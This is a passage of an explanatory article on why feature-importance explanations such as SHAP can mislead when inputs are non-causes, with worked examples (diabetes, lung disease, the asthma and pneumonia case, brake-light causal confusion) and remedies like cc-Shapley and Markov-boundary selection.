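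φ(X_j) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( E[Y | X_j, S] − E[Y | S] ).

S is a set of other inputs that came out earlier, called the context, and the factor in square brackets is the probability that a random order puts exactly that set before X_j. (In this formula and in the methods below, S is a set and not the cough score.)

In the breakfast example, the two inputs for one patient are a glucose reading of 129 and 10 grams of carbohydrate eaten. Before either input is known, the patient's probability of diabetes is 15 percent. Knowing only the glucose reading doesn't change this probability, because 129 is exactly halfway between the averages for patients without diabetes (109) and with it (149). Knowing only what the patient ate doesn't change it either. Knowing both raises it to 99.8 percent, as before.

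- If breakfast comes first, its contribution is 0 and the reading contributes 0.85.
- If the reading comes first, its contribution is 0 and breakfast contributes 0.85.

Each therefore has a Shapley value of about +0.42. For the patient with the same reading who ate 110 grams, both values are about −0.075. These values make a small breakfast seem like strong evidence of diabetes and a large one seem protective. Martin and Haufe computed the values for 10,000 simulated patients and found that the contribution of breakfast was consistently lower the more carbohydrate the patient ate.

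The next example is more worrying than the breakfast one, because the input is a cause of diabetes but the explanation reverses the direction of its effect. The inputs are body mass index, blood glucose and average blood sugar. By construction, a higher index raises the probability of diabetes, from 12 percent at an index of 25 to 27 percent at 35. It also raises both sugar measurements directly. The Shapley value of the index averages its contribution over four contexts: alone, with either measurement, and with both. Alone, a high index correctly counts towards diabetes. But once a sugar measurement is known, a high index offers another explanation for a high reading, so the same reading is weaker evidence of diabetes in a heavy patient. The index's contributions in these contexts are negative and outweigh the positive one, so the chart shows a high body mass index lowering the risk of diabetes.

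Martin and Haufe wrote the equations by hand, so the example shows that a reversal can happen but not that it is common. They then generated 3,000 random linear models, each with eight inputs and a target, and compared one input's regression coefficient before and after adding a second input. Where the second input was a collider on nearly all the relevant paths, the coefficient usually changed a lot. When they set the second input by intervention instead of observing it, the coefficient did not change. An algorithm recovered the causal graphs from the data, but this is less impressive because the simulated data met its assumptions (linear equations and noise that does not follow a bell curve).

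Martin and Haufe also used a well-known 2005 dataset of protein concentrations measured in cells, predicting the level of a protein called PKA from seven others. On its own, a high level of the protein PKC goes with slightly more PKA, but PKC's Shapley values were mixed or even negative. Collider bias is the likely reason, because PKC has several paths to PKA that run through colliders. This result is weaker evidence than the invented cases, where the right answer is known. No one knows the correct importance scores for these proteins, and Martin and Haufe computed theirs on data simulated from a model that they had fitted to the published graph.

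### When a shared cause is missing

Yellow fingers can get weight in a model of lung cancer in a different way. Let H be how much a person has smoked, F the staining of the fingers and Y a score for lung disease:

F = H + noise
Y = H + noise

Smoking (H) and both noise terms have variance 1. If the model has H, the best prediction is H and the stains (F) get a weight of zero. If smoking wasn't recorded, the best prediction is 0.5·F. Its mean squared error is 1.5, compared with 2 for a model with no inputs, so the stains are well worth including. But an explanation of this model will attribute half a point of disease to each unit of staining, even though removing the stains would have no effect on the disease.

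Including an inaccurate measure of the shared cause solves only part of the problem. Suppose that a questionnaire measures smoking with as much error as the stains do. The best prediction is then one third of the questionnaire score plus one third of the stain score. The weight on the stains falls from 0.5 to 0.33, but the stains now look as important as reported smoking.

Unlike pollen, the stains correlate with the disease. Testing inputs only for association with the target will therefore flag a suppressor but not the stains.

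A model may give importance to an input that has no effect on the target even when their shared cause is also an input. Zapata Gonzalez simulated a factory in which batch size affects both the number of workers and energy use, but the number of workers does not affect energy use. He trained six kinds of model on 8,000 batches to predict energy use from all the other variables, including batch size. Given batch size and the other direct cause, productivity, a perfect model would have ignored the number of workers, but all six gave it substantial importance. Batch size and the number of workers rise and fall together, so a model fitted to limited, noisy data can predict almost as well from one as from the other.

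In the most striking case, a method that searches for a short formula found one that contained productivity and the number of workers but not batch size. On new data, the formula's total error was only 0.75 percent of total energy use. When Zapata Gonzalez used it to predict energy use if every batch had 300 units, the error rose to 42 percent, because a formula without batch size cannot respond to a change in batch size.

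| Models | Error on new data | Error when batch size is set to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| trained on all inputs | 0.2 to 7.8% | 8.7 to 42.4% |
| built along the causal graph | 0.1 to 12.6% | 0.3 to 6.2% |

The last column combines two problems with the models trained on all inputs. They attributed an effect to an input that is not a cause, and they received the old values for staffing and productivity, which a change in batch size would have altered. The graph-based models updated those values first and had the advantage of the correct graph. On four benchmark datasets with more complicated relations, the gap was much smaller, with errors of 104 to 109 percent for the graph-based models and 112 to 116 percent for the rest.

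### Removing the input or changing the explanation

Removing the cough score from the lung model corrects the explanation. Pollen then has no open path to the disease and gets a weight of zero, while lung damage gets its correct weight of 1. However, the squared error doubles from 0.5 to 1. Removing pollen instead would hide its odd-looking minus sign, but the cough score would keep a third of the weight. A builder who deletes only the inputs that look absurd may therefore leave in the one that distorts the explanation.

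Removing non-causal inputs is not always possible. A model that diagnoses diabetes from breakfast and glucose has no causes of diabetes among its inputs. Without the glucose reading, it can only predict the average rate of diabetes. In such cases, the alternative is to keep the model and compute the explanation differently.

The 2014 paper by Haufe and others proposed a simple correction for linear models, which Wilming and colleagues describe. Instead of reporting an input's weight, report its covariance with the model's prediction:

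a_j = Cov(X_j, Ŷ).

This score is called the *activation pattern*. It answers a different question, namely how the input tends to vary as the prediction rises. Here are both scores for the lung model, next to the real effect of raising each input by one unit:

| Input | Real effect on severity | Weight in the model | Covariance with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, smoke exposure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
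| X, lung damage | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| S, cough score | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| W, pollen | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Pollen now correctly gets a value of zero, and smoke exposure has a nonzero value again. But the cough score has the highest value. The sizes depend on the units, so the zeros are more informative than the ranking. The correction works for suppressors but not for effects of the target or for yellow fingers, because those do vary with the prediction.

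Two papers extend the idea beyond linear models. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, apply it to models that add up one curve per input. These curves can credit suppressors just as linear weights do, even though people often call such models interpretable by design. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, handle arbitrary models in two steps. They first approximate the model near the case being explained with a linear one, as LIME does. They then regress the inputs of nearby training examples on the output of that approximation, so that an input which does not vary with the output gets a score near zero. They use this output rather than the true target because the target would "explain the task, not the model".

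On artificial images with known answers, their method beat the other explanation methods in the harder tasks. But simple edge-detection filters did as well or better in one of these tasks, where shapes appeared in random positions on correlated noise. The method also needs enough representative training data near each case, and it assumes that the same position means roughly the same thing in every example. This holds for aligned brain scans but not for ordinary photographs.

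Martin and Haufe object that these corrections amount to scoring each input by itself, and so miss inputs that are informative only in combination. Their example is Y = X₁·X₂, where each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but they incorrectly state that the importance of each input alone is zero. Their own formula, E[Y | X₁] − E[Y], gives X₁/2 − 1/4. Learning that X₁ is 1 raises the expected target from 1/4 to 1/2, and learning that it is 0 lowers it to 0.

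The objection holds if each input is either −1 or +1. Y is then equally likely to be −1 or +1 whatever the value of X₁, and the same is true for X₂. Neither input alone helps predict Y, although together they determine it completely. Gjølbye and colleagues test their method on a problem of this kind, and it assigns importance to both inputs because it analyses one neighbourhood at a time. Near a case where X₂ is positive, a higher X₁ goes with a higher prediction, a relationship that a single score for the whole dataset would have averaged out.

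### Causal versions of Shapley values

Martin and Haufe want to keep the combinations and lose the collider bias. Their *cc-Shapley* values (for "causal context") use the same random orders and probabilities as before but change what happens to the context. Ordinary Shapley values observe the context, while cc-Shapley values set it by intervention:

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

To compute this for one input and one context, they proceed as follows.

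1. Start from a structural causal model with an equation for every variable. If only the graph is available, estimate each equation by regressing the variable on its parents.
2. Delete the arrows into the context variables, and draw their values from their usual joint distribution.
3. Simulate the input and the target in this altered world.
4. Train one model to predict the target from the context, and another to predict it from the context plus the input.
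5. Subtract the first prediction from the second.

The final score is the weighted average of these differences over all contexts. In the breakfast example, setting the glucose level cuts its links to both breakfast and diabetes. Breakfast then gives no information about diabetes, so its score is exactly zero. Martin and Haufe prove that any input that the graph separates from the target gets zero in every context. In their other examples, a high body mass index again counted towards diabetes, and PKC kept its slight positive association.

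Several other methods combine Shapley values with causal graphs. Martin and Haufe compare them on the breakfast example. The table shows what their formulas give for the patient who ate 10 grams and had a reading of 129.

| Method | Breakfast | Glucose reading |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary Shapley | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| causal Shapley | about +0.33 | about +0.52 |
| asymmetric Shapley (modified) | 0 | +0.85 |
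| cc-Shapley | 0 | +0.42 |

*Do-Shapley* values are computed by intervening on the input as well as the context. In this model, neither eating breakfast nor changing the glucose reading causes diabetes, so both inputs get a value of zero. Zero is the right value for someone who wants to prevent the disease, but it doesn't help in judging which test result indicates it.

*Causal Shapley* values use the same interventions but measure the effect on the model's prediction rather than on the target. Both inputs cause the prediction, so both get credit, and breakfast looks protective again.

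*Asymmetric Shapley* values still use ordinary observation but allow only orders in which causes come before their effects. Breakfast always comes before glucose, so the method never calculates what breakfast adds once the glucose reading is known. Martin and Haufe had to adapt the method to refer to the target instead of the model, and they found that it then worked well in this example. They object to how it handles chains. X gets credit if it acts on Y through M, because X comes first, but it gets none if Y acts on X through M, because M then comes first and blocks X. The cc-Shapley average always includes the case with no context, so X keeps some credit in both chains.

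As the last row of the table shows, ordinary Shapley values add up to the whole difference of 0.85 between this patient's probability and the average. The cc-Shapley values add up to only half of that, and the other half is not assigned to any input. Martin and Haufe accept this as a consequence of treating an input differently from its context. Readers used to SHAP charts, where the bars add up to the prediction, could easily misread cc-Shapley charts.

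More importantly, cc-Shapley corrects only for colliders. It gives the glucose reading +0.42 although the reading does not cause diabetes, and it would also credit the cough score in the lung model. It credits effects of the target by design, because a method that ignored them could not explain a diagnostic model. But a cc-Shapley chart does not show what to change to prevent the disease.

The method also takes a lot of computation. For each input, it needs a calculation with two trained models for every possible set of the other inputs. That is 64 sets per input for the seven proteins and more than 500,000 for a model with 20 inputs. Martin and Haufe mention faster approximations but did not test any. They assume a known graph with no unmeasured common causes, which they call "typically an oversimplification". The method does not apply directly to images, because a given pixel has no fixed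 meaning.

### What should feature importance mean?

A defender of ordinary SHAP values can reply that they are right to give pollen a nonzero score, because the lung model uses pollen, and that a score of zero would be false. If the pollen sensor broke and reported zero every day, the predictions would get worse, and an engineer looking for the fault would want to know that the model depends on pollen.

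In their benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues define two sets of important inputs, those that influence the model's decision and those that are statistically related to the target. A suppressor belongs only to the first set. Haufe and colleagues, from the same group, nevertheless argue that a useful method should have what they call the *statistical association property*, meaning that it gives a non-zero score only to inputs associated with the target. They consider this property necessary for finding faults in models, making scientific discoveries and choosing what to change in the world.

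The argument is convincing for the second and third purposes but goes too far for the first, as one of their own examples shows. In it, a developer wants to know which inputs a model uses in order to prune the rest. A method with the association property would give pollen a score of zero, so the developer would remove it and the error would rise by a third. This developer needs a method that gives credit to suppressors such as pollen.

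Their example of a hiring model is harder to settle. Suppose a regulator finds a non-zero weight on sex. The model may be favouring one sex, or it may be subtracting a baseline difference between men and women in another input, such as a test score, that has nothing to do with how well they work. In the second case the weight makes the decisions *less* dependent on sex, and deleting sex as an input could make them less fair. The weight is the same in both cases, so the regulator can tell them apart only by knowing how the data came about.

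Haufe and colleagues use a simple example to show that even "what the model uses" is ambiguous. Let X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ is independent of the target Y. The best model adds the two inputs, which gives exactly Y. If someone edits X₂ in the data file, the prediction changes. If someone changes X₂ in the world, X₁ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the prediction stays the same. Whether the model "uses" X₂ therefore depends on which of these changes one means.

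Dependencies among inputs can therefore distort an explanation even when the question is only about the model. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) searched for the smallest sets of inputs that, if changed, would have altered a neural network's prediction. In a case study on the US food assistance programme, they ran the search once with a causal model of how the inputs affect one another and once without. Leaving out the causal model more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9 percent of the causes reported without it were spurious according to that model. The 14.9 percent figure depends on a causal model in which every variable is either yes or no.

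Someone affected by a decision may want to know why it went against them in particular. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everybody else without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. SHAP tends to divide the responsibility about equally between her gender and her credit score, although the bank never looked at her score. Changing either one alone doesn't identify the reason, because she would have failed the check as a man with the same score and would still have been rejected as a woman with a better one. Their method changes her gender while holding fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check. Under that condition she gets the loan, so her gender ranks above her credit score as the reason. The calculation needs a full causal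 model of how the bank makes decisions, including the credit check it skipped for Alice.

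## Causes made redundant by other inputs, and overfitting

An explanation can also mislead by understating the importance of a real cause, as with the zero weight on smoke exposure (A) in the lung model.

The equation for severity, Y = X + noise, shows why the weight is zero. Once a clinic knows a patient's lung damage (X), only the noise remains unknown, and the noise is independent of smoke exposure. Yu and colleagues call the general rule the *Markov condition*, which says that a variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents (its direct causes). A model that has all the direct causes as inputs therefore gains nothing from indirect ones, unless it also uses an effect of the target that an indirect cause influences by a separate route. If smoke made people cough even without lung disease, a model with the cough score would need smoke exposure for the same reason it needs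 pollen.

In a clinic without lung scans, the best prediction from smoke exposure alone is Ŷ = A. Its expected squared error is 2, compared with 3 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for a model that uses lung damage.

### When the block fails

Lung damage makes smoke exposure redundant only if the clinic measures the damage exactly. Suppose that it has a scan score instead:

X* = X + error,

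where the error has variance 1. The best prediction from the scan alone is 0.67·X*, with a squared error of 1.67. With smoke exposure as a second input, the best prediction is

Ŷ = 0.5·A + 0.5·X*,

and the error falls to 1.5. Smoke exposure helps because it provides information about the part of the lung damage that the scan gets wrong. If the scan error has variance v, the weight on smoke exposure is v/(1 + v), so it is 0.09 for a precise scan (v = 0.1) and 0.8 for a poor one (v = 4).

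*An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018) gives an example in which exercise burns calories and burning calories reduces weight. Exercise and weight loss are independent given the calories a person actually burned, but not given a noisy measurement of them.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error*, calculate how much association gets through. In their example, one variable causes two others and has a correlation of ρ with each. Its measurement error has a standard deviation γ times that of the variable itself. The two effects then keep a partial correlation (the correlation left after accounting for the measured cause) of

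γ²ρ² / (1 + γ² − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.7, this is 0 for a perfect measurement, 0.16 when γ is 0.5, and 0.32 when γ is 1. It approaches 0.49, the full correlation between the two effects, as the measurement becomes useless. The same formula applies to a chain with these correlations.

A second path from the cause to the target has a similar effect if no input captures it. Suppose smoke also strains the heart, which makes the disease worse, and nobody measures the heart. Lung damage then blocks only one of the two paths, so smoke exposure keeps some weight even if the scan is perfect.

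The weight on smoke exposure does not show which of these problems a clinic has. Consider two clinics in which all the noise follows a bell curve. The first has the noisy scan described above. In the second, the scan is exact, lung damage is A plus noise of variance 2, and severity is

Y = 0.5·X + 0.5·A + noise of variance 1.5,

where 0.5·A is the route through the heart. Smoke exposure, scan score and severity have exactly the same joint distribution in both clinics, so no amount of data on these three variables can tell them apart. In both, reducing smoke exposure by one unit lowers severity by 1. But reducing lung damage by one unit lowers severity by 1 in the first clinic and by only 0.5 in the second.

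An unmeasured cause that lung damage and severity share would break the block as well, because it would make lung damage a collider.

### What redundant inputs cost

A redundant input would not harm a linear model's predictions if the data were unlimited, because its weight would be exactly zero. When the weight is estimated from limited data, it is slightly off, so the model adds a small multiple of an irrelevant number to every prediction. This is a simple form of overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data that do not recur in new cases.

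For linear regression, the average prediction error added by overfitting has an exact formula. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) give a short proof of this classical result in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*. Suppose there are n patients and p inputs, the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero, and the noise in the target has variance σ².

1. The estimated weights miss the true ones by random amounts. For a given table of inputs M, with n rows and p columns, these errors have the covariance matrix σ²(MᵀM)⁻¹.
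2. For a new patient from the same population, whose inputs have covariance matrix Σ, the wrong weights add an expected squared error of σ² · trace(Σ(MᵀM)⁻¹).
3. Averaged over all possible samples, (MᵀM)⁻¹ equals Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1). Σ then cancels, leaving the trace of a p-by-p identity matrix, which is p.

The result is

excess error = σ²p / (n − p − 1),

for n greater than p + 1. With σ² = 1 it gives these values:

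| Inputs | 100 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.05 |
| 80 | 4.21 | 0.09 |

Noise contributes an error of 1 in every case, so using 50 inputs with 100 patients doubles the total error. If only 5 of the 50 matter, dropping the other 45 removes almost all the added error. With 1,000 patients, the same 45 inputs add less than 0.05 to the error.

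*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) gives a simpler version of the formula, σ²p/n, for predictions at the same input values as in the training data. With 50 inputs and 100 patients, the result is 0.5, about half the added error for new patients. Even the larger figure can be too low. In simulations by Sudjianto and Burakov, the exact formulas understated the error in small samples when extreme input values were more common than under a bell curve.

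Because Σ cancels, correlations among the inputs do not affect the average prediction error, but they make the individual weights less certain. In the lung model with 100 patients, the estimated weight on lung damage has a standard deviation of 0.07 when lung damage is the only input and 0.10 when smoke exposure is included. The estimated weight on smoke exposure, which should be zero, has a standard deviation of 0.14, or 0.34 with only 20 patients. A small clinic could easily conclude that smoke is protective, or that it is harmful apart from its effect on the lungs, even though the clinic's predictions would be only slightly less accurate.

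With little data, it can even pay to drop inputs that contain real information. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that reducing the inputs from p to r lowers the expected error if the information lost is worth less than

σ²(p − r) / (n − p − 1),

where the loss is the increase in error that dropping the inputs would cause with unlimited data. In the clinic with the noisy scan, smoke exposure lowers the error from 1.67 to 1.5, so the loss is 0.17. The formula puts the break-even point at 12 patients, and a clinic with fewer should use the scan alone. For 45 weak inputs out of 50, with σ² = 1 and 100 patients, dropping all 45 pays as long as their combined contribution is below 0.92. With 1,000 patients the limit is 0.047.

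### Results with the true Markov boundary

Most models in current use are not plain linear regressions, and many limit the influence of useless inputs. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, measured how much accuracy such models still lose when given these inputs. They generated 3,450 artificial prediction tasks from random causal graphs, each with 1,000 samples and between 40 and 1,000 inputs. Since they had built the graphs, they knew the target's Markov boundary in every task. They trained six kinds of model on all inputs and again on the boundary alone, then compared the root mean squared error on test data.

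| Model | How it treats extra inputs | Median reduction in error with the true boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | shrinks the weights but keeps every input | 35% |
| Neural network | receives every input | 24% |
| TabICL | receives the whole table | 18% |
| TabPFN | receives the whole table | 12% |
| XGBoost | chooses an input for each split | 4% |
| Lasso | sets many weights to exactly zero | 2% |

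TabICL and TabPFN are transformers pretrained on millions of artificial tables, so they can predict from a new table without further training. The 35 percent for ridge regression corresponds to about 58 percent in squared error, the measure used for the lung model.

Lasso and XGBoost gain little because they already do much of the selection. Lasso is a linear regression that penalizes the absolute size of the weights, so an input that barely improves the fit gets a weight of zero. XGBoost builds many small decision trees and, at each branch, picks the input that best separates the remaining cases, so it rarely picks a redundant one. The percentages compare each model only with itself, so they do not show which model predicts best.

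The gains were small with fewer than 200 inputs and largest when a table had many inputs but few of them belonged to the boundary. The type of equation used in the simulation, such as linear or nonlinear, made little difference.

In other tests, TabPFN ignored useless inputs almost perfectly, which may seem to conflict with the 12 percent. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), its accuracy stayed high as the number of inputs grew from 4 to 512, with only two of them informative. In *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) added up to seven useless inputs for every original one in 42 real datasets. The share of variance explained by TabPFN's second version fell by a median of only 0.0014. TabICL's second version was also stable, but TabDPT, a similar model, lost 0.0713.

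Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of useless input each study used. Zhao and colleagues created useless inputs by shuffling the values of existing columns, which removes any relation to the target. A blocked ancestor such as smoke exposure does correlate with the target, so a model can learn to ignore it only by taking the other inputs into account. Many of the extra inputs in Wan and colleagues' tasks were probably of this kind.

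Wan and colleagues also tested slightly wrong input sets by removing inputs from the true boundary or adding inputs that did not belong to it. In every comparison they report, omitting a needed input hurt performance more on average than adding a redundant one. The ratio between the two effects was very large for lasso, because an extra input barely hurt its performance. For ridge regression, the ratio shrank as the number of inputs grew.

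The lung model shows why adding a redundant input does much less harm than leaving out a needed one. With 100 patients, adding smoke exposure to a model that has lung damage raises the expected error by about 0.01, and this increase disappears as the clinic collects more data. Replacing lung damage with smoke exposure raises the error by about 1, and more data will not reduce it. When it is unclear whether an input is redundant, keeping it is therefore usually better for accuracy, unless data are scarce and the input is weak. Wan and colleagues estimate that TabPFN does better with a selected set than with all inputs only if the set includes at least roughly 80 percent of the boundary.

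Measurement error is another reason for caution. Wan and colleagues note that inputs outside the boundary can be valuable when a variable inside it is missing or noisy. For example, smoke exposure is valuable to the clinic with the poor scan.

These results support removing redundant inputs but not effects of the target, because the boundary includes those effects. When Wan and colleagues kept only the target's parents and children, which left out inputs like pollen, both ridge regression and TabPFN became much less accurate. The evidence also comes from simulations in which the researchers knew the boundary, and boundaries estimated from the data rarely beat the full set of inputs. All the tasks involved predicting a number, so the gains may be larger or smaller for yes/no outcomes.

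### Direct and total effects

Dropping smoke exposure from a model that already includes lung damage as an input does not reduce accuracy, but the explanation leaves out the cause that an employer could do most about. If smoke exposure stays in, a reader may conclude from its zero weight that it is harmless.

The zero is the correct direct effect of smoke exposure, but not its total effect. The *total effect* is the change in average severity when somebody changes the exposure by one unit and everything downstream responds. The *direct effect* is the change when somebody changes the exposure by one unit while holding the other variables in the model fixed. Smoke harms people only by damaging their lungs, so its total effect is 1 and its direct effect, with lung damage held fixed, is 0. Lung damage is a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause acts.

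| Inputs | Weight on smoke exposure | Weight on lung damage | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and X | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X | (not included) | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | (not included) | 2 |

An employer considering a ventilation system needs the total effect of smoke exposure on severity, which appears only in the least accurate of the three models. That model's weight on smoke exposure equals the total effect because exposure and severity have no common cause. If older workers had both smokier jobs and worse disease for other reasons, the model would also need age as an input.

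Shapley values can give a root cause some credit even when the model ignores it, but the amount depends on the version. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the season affects the temperature, and the temperature affects how many people rent bicycles. If a model predicts rentals from temperature alone, the *marginal* version, which treats the inputs as unrelated, gives the season no credit. It explains a 13-degree day the same way in autumn and winter, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

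The same calculations apply to the model Ŷ = X. Take a patient whose smoke exposure is 2 and whose lung damage is 3, where the average of both is zero. Each version divides the prediction of 3 differently:

| Version | Smoke exposure | Lung damage |
|---|---|---|
| marginal | 0 | 3 |
| causal, averaged over both orders | 1 | 2 |
| causal, cause always first | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, smoke exposure gets credit for the 2 units of lung damage expected from it, and lung damage gets credit only for the unexpected unit. Heskes and colleagues also split each value into a direct and an indirect part, and the credit for smoke exposure is entirely indirect. They think the choice between the last two versions depends on context, and cite research suggesting that people tend to blame the first cause in a sequence of events.

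Urbaniak and colleagues object to the averaged version because it can give both inputs the same value, as it does here when smoke exposure and lung damage are both 2. This hides the fact that one acts only through the other. They also point out that SHAP gives every input a value of zero when all the variables are at their averages, even though the causes work the same way for that patient as for anyone else.

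*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) trained a boosted-tree model on real US mortgage data to predict which applications lenders denied. SHAP attributed 0.8 percentage points of the denial risk to race. A causal analysis of the same data estimated that race had a direct effect of 1.9 points and an indirect effect of 6.1 points through mediators such as credit score and debt-to-income ratio. SHAP assigned most of the indirect effect to the mediators, so a reader who looked only at the SHAP value for race would miss most of that effect. The comparison is not exact, because a SHAP value measures a departure from the average prediction, while a causal effect is a difference between two conditions. The causal estimates also depend on the assumed causal graph.

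Whether to report the direct or the total effect depends on the question. A regulator who asks whether lenders treat similar applicants differently needs something close to the direct effect, while one who asks how much race matters for getting a mortgage needs the total effect.

### The asthma case

In the lung model, the total effect is the more useful guide to prevention, but a hospital example shows that a total effect can also be dangerously misleading.

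*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The hospitals hoped to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One system learned readable rules from the data, including one that assigned a *lower* risk of dying to patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. A talk abstract from AAAS, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing problems earlier and seek help sooner.

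Asthma would pass any sorting of inputs by causal role. It comes before the pneumonia, and it plausibly affects the risk of death in two opposite ways, by making the illness more dangerous and by leading to better care. Some invented numbers show how the two can combine:

| | Risk of death without intensive care | Risk of death with it | Share who receive it | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
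| No asthma | 10% | 2.5% | 10% | 9.25% |
| Asthma | 20% | 5% | 90% | 6.5% |

Asthma doubles the risk of death at either level of care, but patients with asthma die less often overall. If the groups are otherwise alike, the total effect of asthma is a reduction of 2.75 percentage points, and a model without information about care will learn it correctly. But this effect depends on doctors continuing to treat asthma as an emergency. If a hospital sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk, their actual risk would rise from 6.5 to 20 percent. To decide whom to admit, the hospital needs to know the risk without intensive care.

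*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that retraining the model with care as an input would probably correct the sign and show asthma raising the risk. But patients receive the care after the decision the model is meant to inform, so the model cannot use it.

The most accurate models in the original project were neural networks, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem in the networks, but they had no easy way to find similar problems that nobody had noticed.

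Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up one curve per input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. It again associated asthma with lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive treatment.

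In this kind of model, a doctor can delete the asthma term or change it by hand. Deleting the term from the finished model is safer than removing the input and retraining, because retraining changes the terms of inputs correlated with asthma. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are both in the data, and their terms could absorb part of the protective effect that the model falsely attributed to asthma.

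*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for such edits and changes the model so that asthma implies an average risk. The paper calls this change conservative because the true risk may be higher. If almost every patient with asthma received intensive care, the data may not show how much higher. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care to find out is usually unethical.

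## How changed conditions and manipulation defeat models that use non-causes

The pneumonia models predicted low risk for patients with asthma, and those predictions would have become wrong if hospitals had stopped treating these patients as emergencies. Inputs that are effects of the target can mislead a model in a similar way, because the process that produces or records each one can change while the disease stays the same. For example, a clinic might change how it scores coughs.

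Suppose the clinic in the lung model buys an automatic cough recorder that doesn't work. Its scores have the same mean as before and the same variance of 5, but they are unrelated to anything else. The model with all the inputs still computes 0.5·X + 0.5·S − 0.5·W, and its expected squared error now has four parts:

- 1 from the noise in severity, which the old cough score partly revealed;
- 0.5 because lung damage (X) gets only half the weight it should have;
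- 1.25 from the random cough scores (S);
- 0.25 from the pollen correction (W), which no longer corrects anything.

The total error is now 3.0, up from 0.5. This equals the variance of severity, so the clinic would do equally well by predicting the average for everyone. A model that uses only lung damage still has an error of 1. Checking correlations would reveal the fault, because the score no longer rises with lung damage, but checking the mean and spread of each column would not.

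Other changes affect the models differently.

| Change | All inputs | X and S | X only |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| cough scores become random | 3.0 | 1.78 | 1 |
| variance of pollen rises from 1 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 1 |
| variance of smoke exposure rises from 1 to 10 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| a treatment halves the effect of lung damage on severity | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.5 |

Pollen does not cause the disease, but including it makes a model that uses cough scores more reliable in an extreme pollen season. A model that uses the cough score without pollen does worst of the three in that season. The new treatment worsens the causal model's predictions most, because patients who benefit from it also cough less, and only the other two models use cough scores.

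Whether to keep the cough score also depends on how common broken recorders are. If a fraction q of patients attend clinics with broken recorders, the model with all inputs has an average error of 0.5 + 2.5q, which is below 1 when q is below 20 percent. A clinic that expects few breakdowns, or expects to notice them quickly, has a good reason to keep the score.

### Why the relation to direct causes lasts

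Severity follows the equation Y = X + noise. A broken recorder replaces the equation for the cough score, S, and a bad pollen season changes the distribution of W. Neither alters the equation for Y, so patients with a given amount of lung damage have the same range of severity as before. The relation between severity and the cough score also depends on the equation for S, so more kinds of change can alter it.

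The general rule is that the distribution of the target given all its direct causes survives changes elsewhere in the graph. It rests on several assumptions:

- The change leaves the target's own equation and noise alone. A new treatment violates this, and so does a new definition of the disease.
- The inputs include every direct cause, measured accurately, and no unmeasured variable affects both the target and an input.
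- The way cases enter the data does not depend on an effect of the target. A hospital that sees only people with a bad cough will find more severe disease at every level of lung damage.

A model must also have learned the relation over the range of the new cases. A model trained only on patients with mild lung damage can be badly wrong about severe damage, even if the true relation is the same for both.

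A model that uses only true causes can still become less accurate when conditions change if those causes are indirect. A clinic without lung scans predicts severity from smoke exposure alone, with an error of 2. If employers hand out masks that halve the effect of smoke on the lungs, the error rises to 2.25, because the masks change an equation that lies between the input and the target. Tests on data from several domains can help show whether real changes resemble the broken recorder more than the masks or the treatment.

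### The brake light

Putting a model to use can itself change conditions in a way that makes the model fail. In imitation learning, a model learns to act by predicting what a person did in recorded situations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that receives the light as an input learns to brake when it is on, and then drives worse than a model without that input.

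A model can predict a driver's recorded actions accurately and still be useless for driving. In a hypothetical example, a camera records ten frames a second for a minute, during which the driver brakes once, for three seconds. The brake light lags one frame behind the pedal. A model that copies the light predicts the driver's action correctly in 598 of the 600 frames, missing only the first frame of braking and the first frame after the driver lets go. When this model drives the car, it brakes only if the light is already on, but the light comes on only if the model brakes, so the car never stops.

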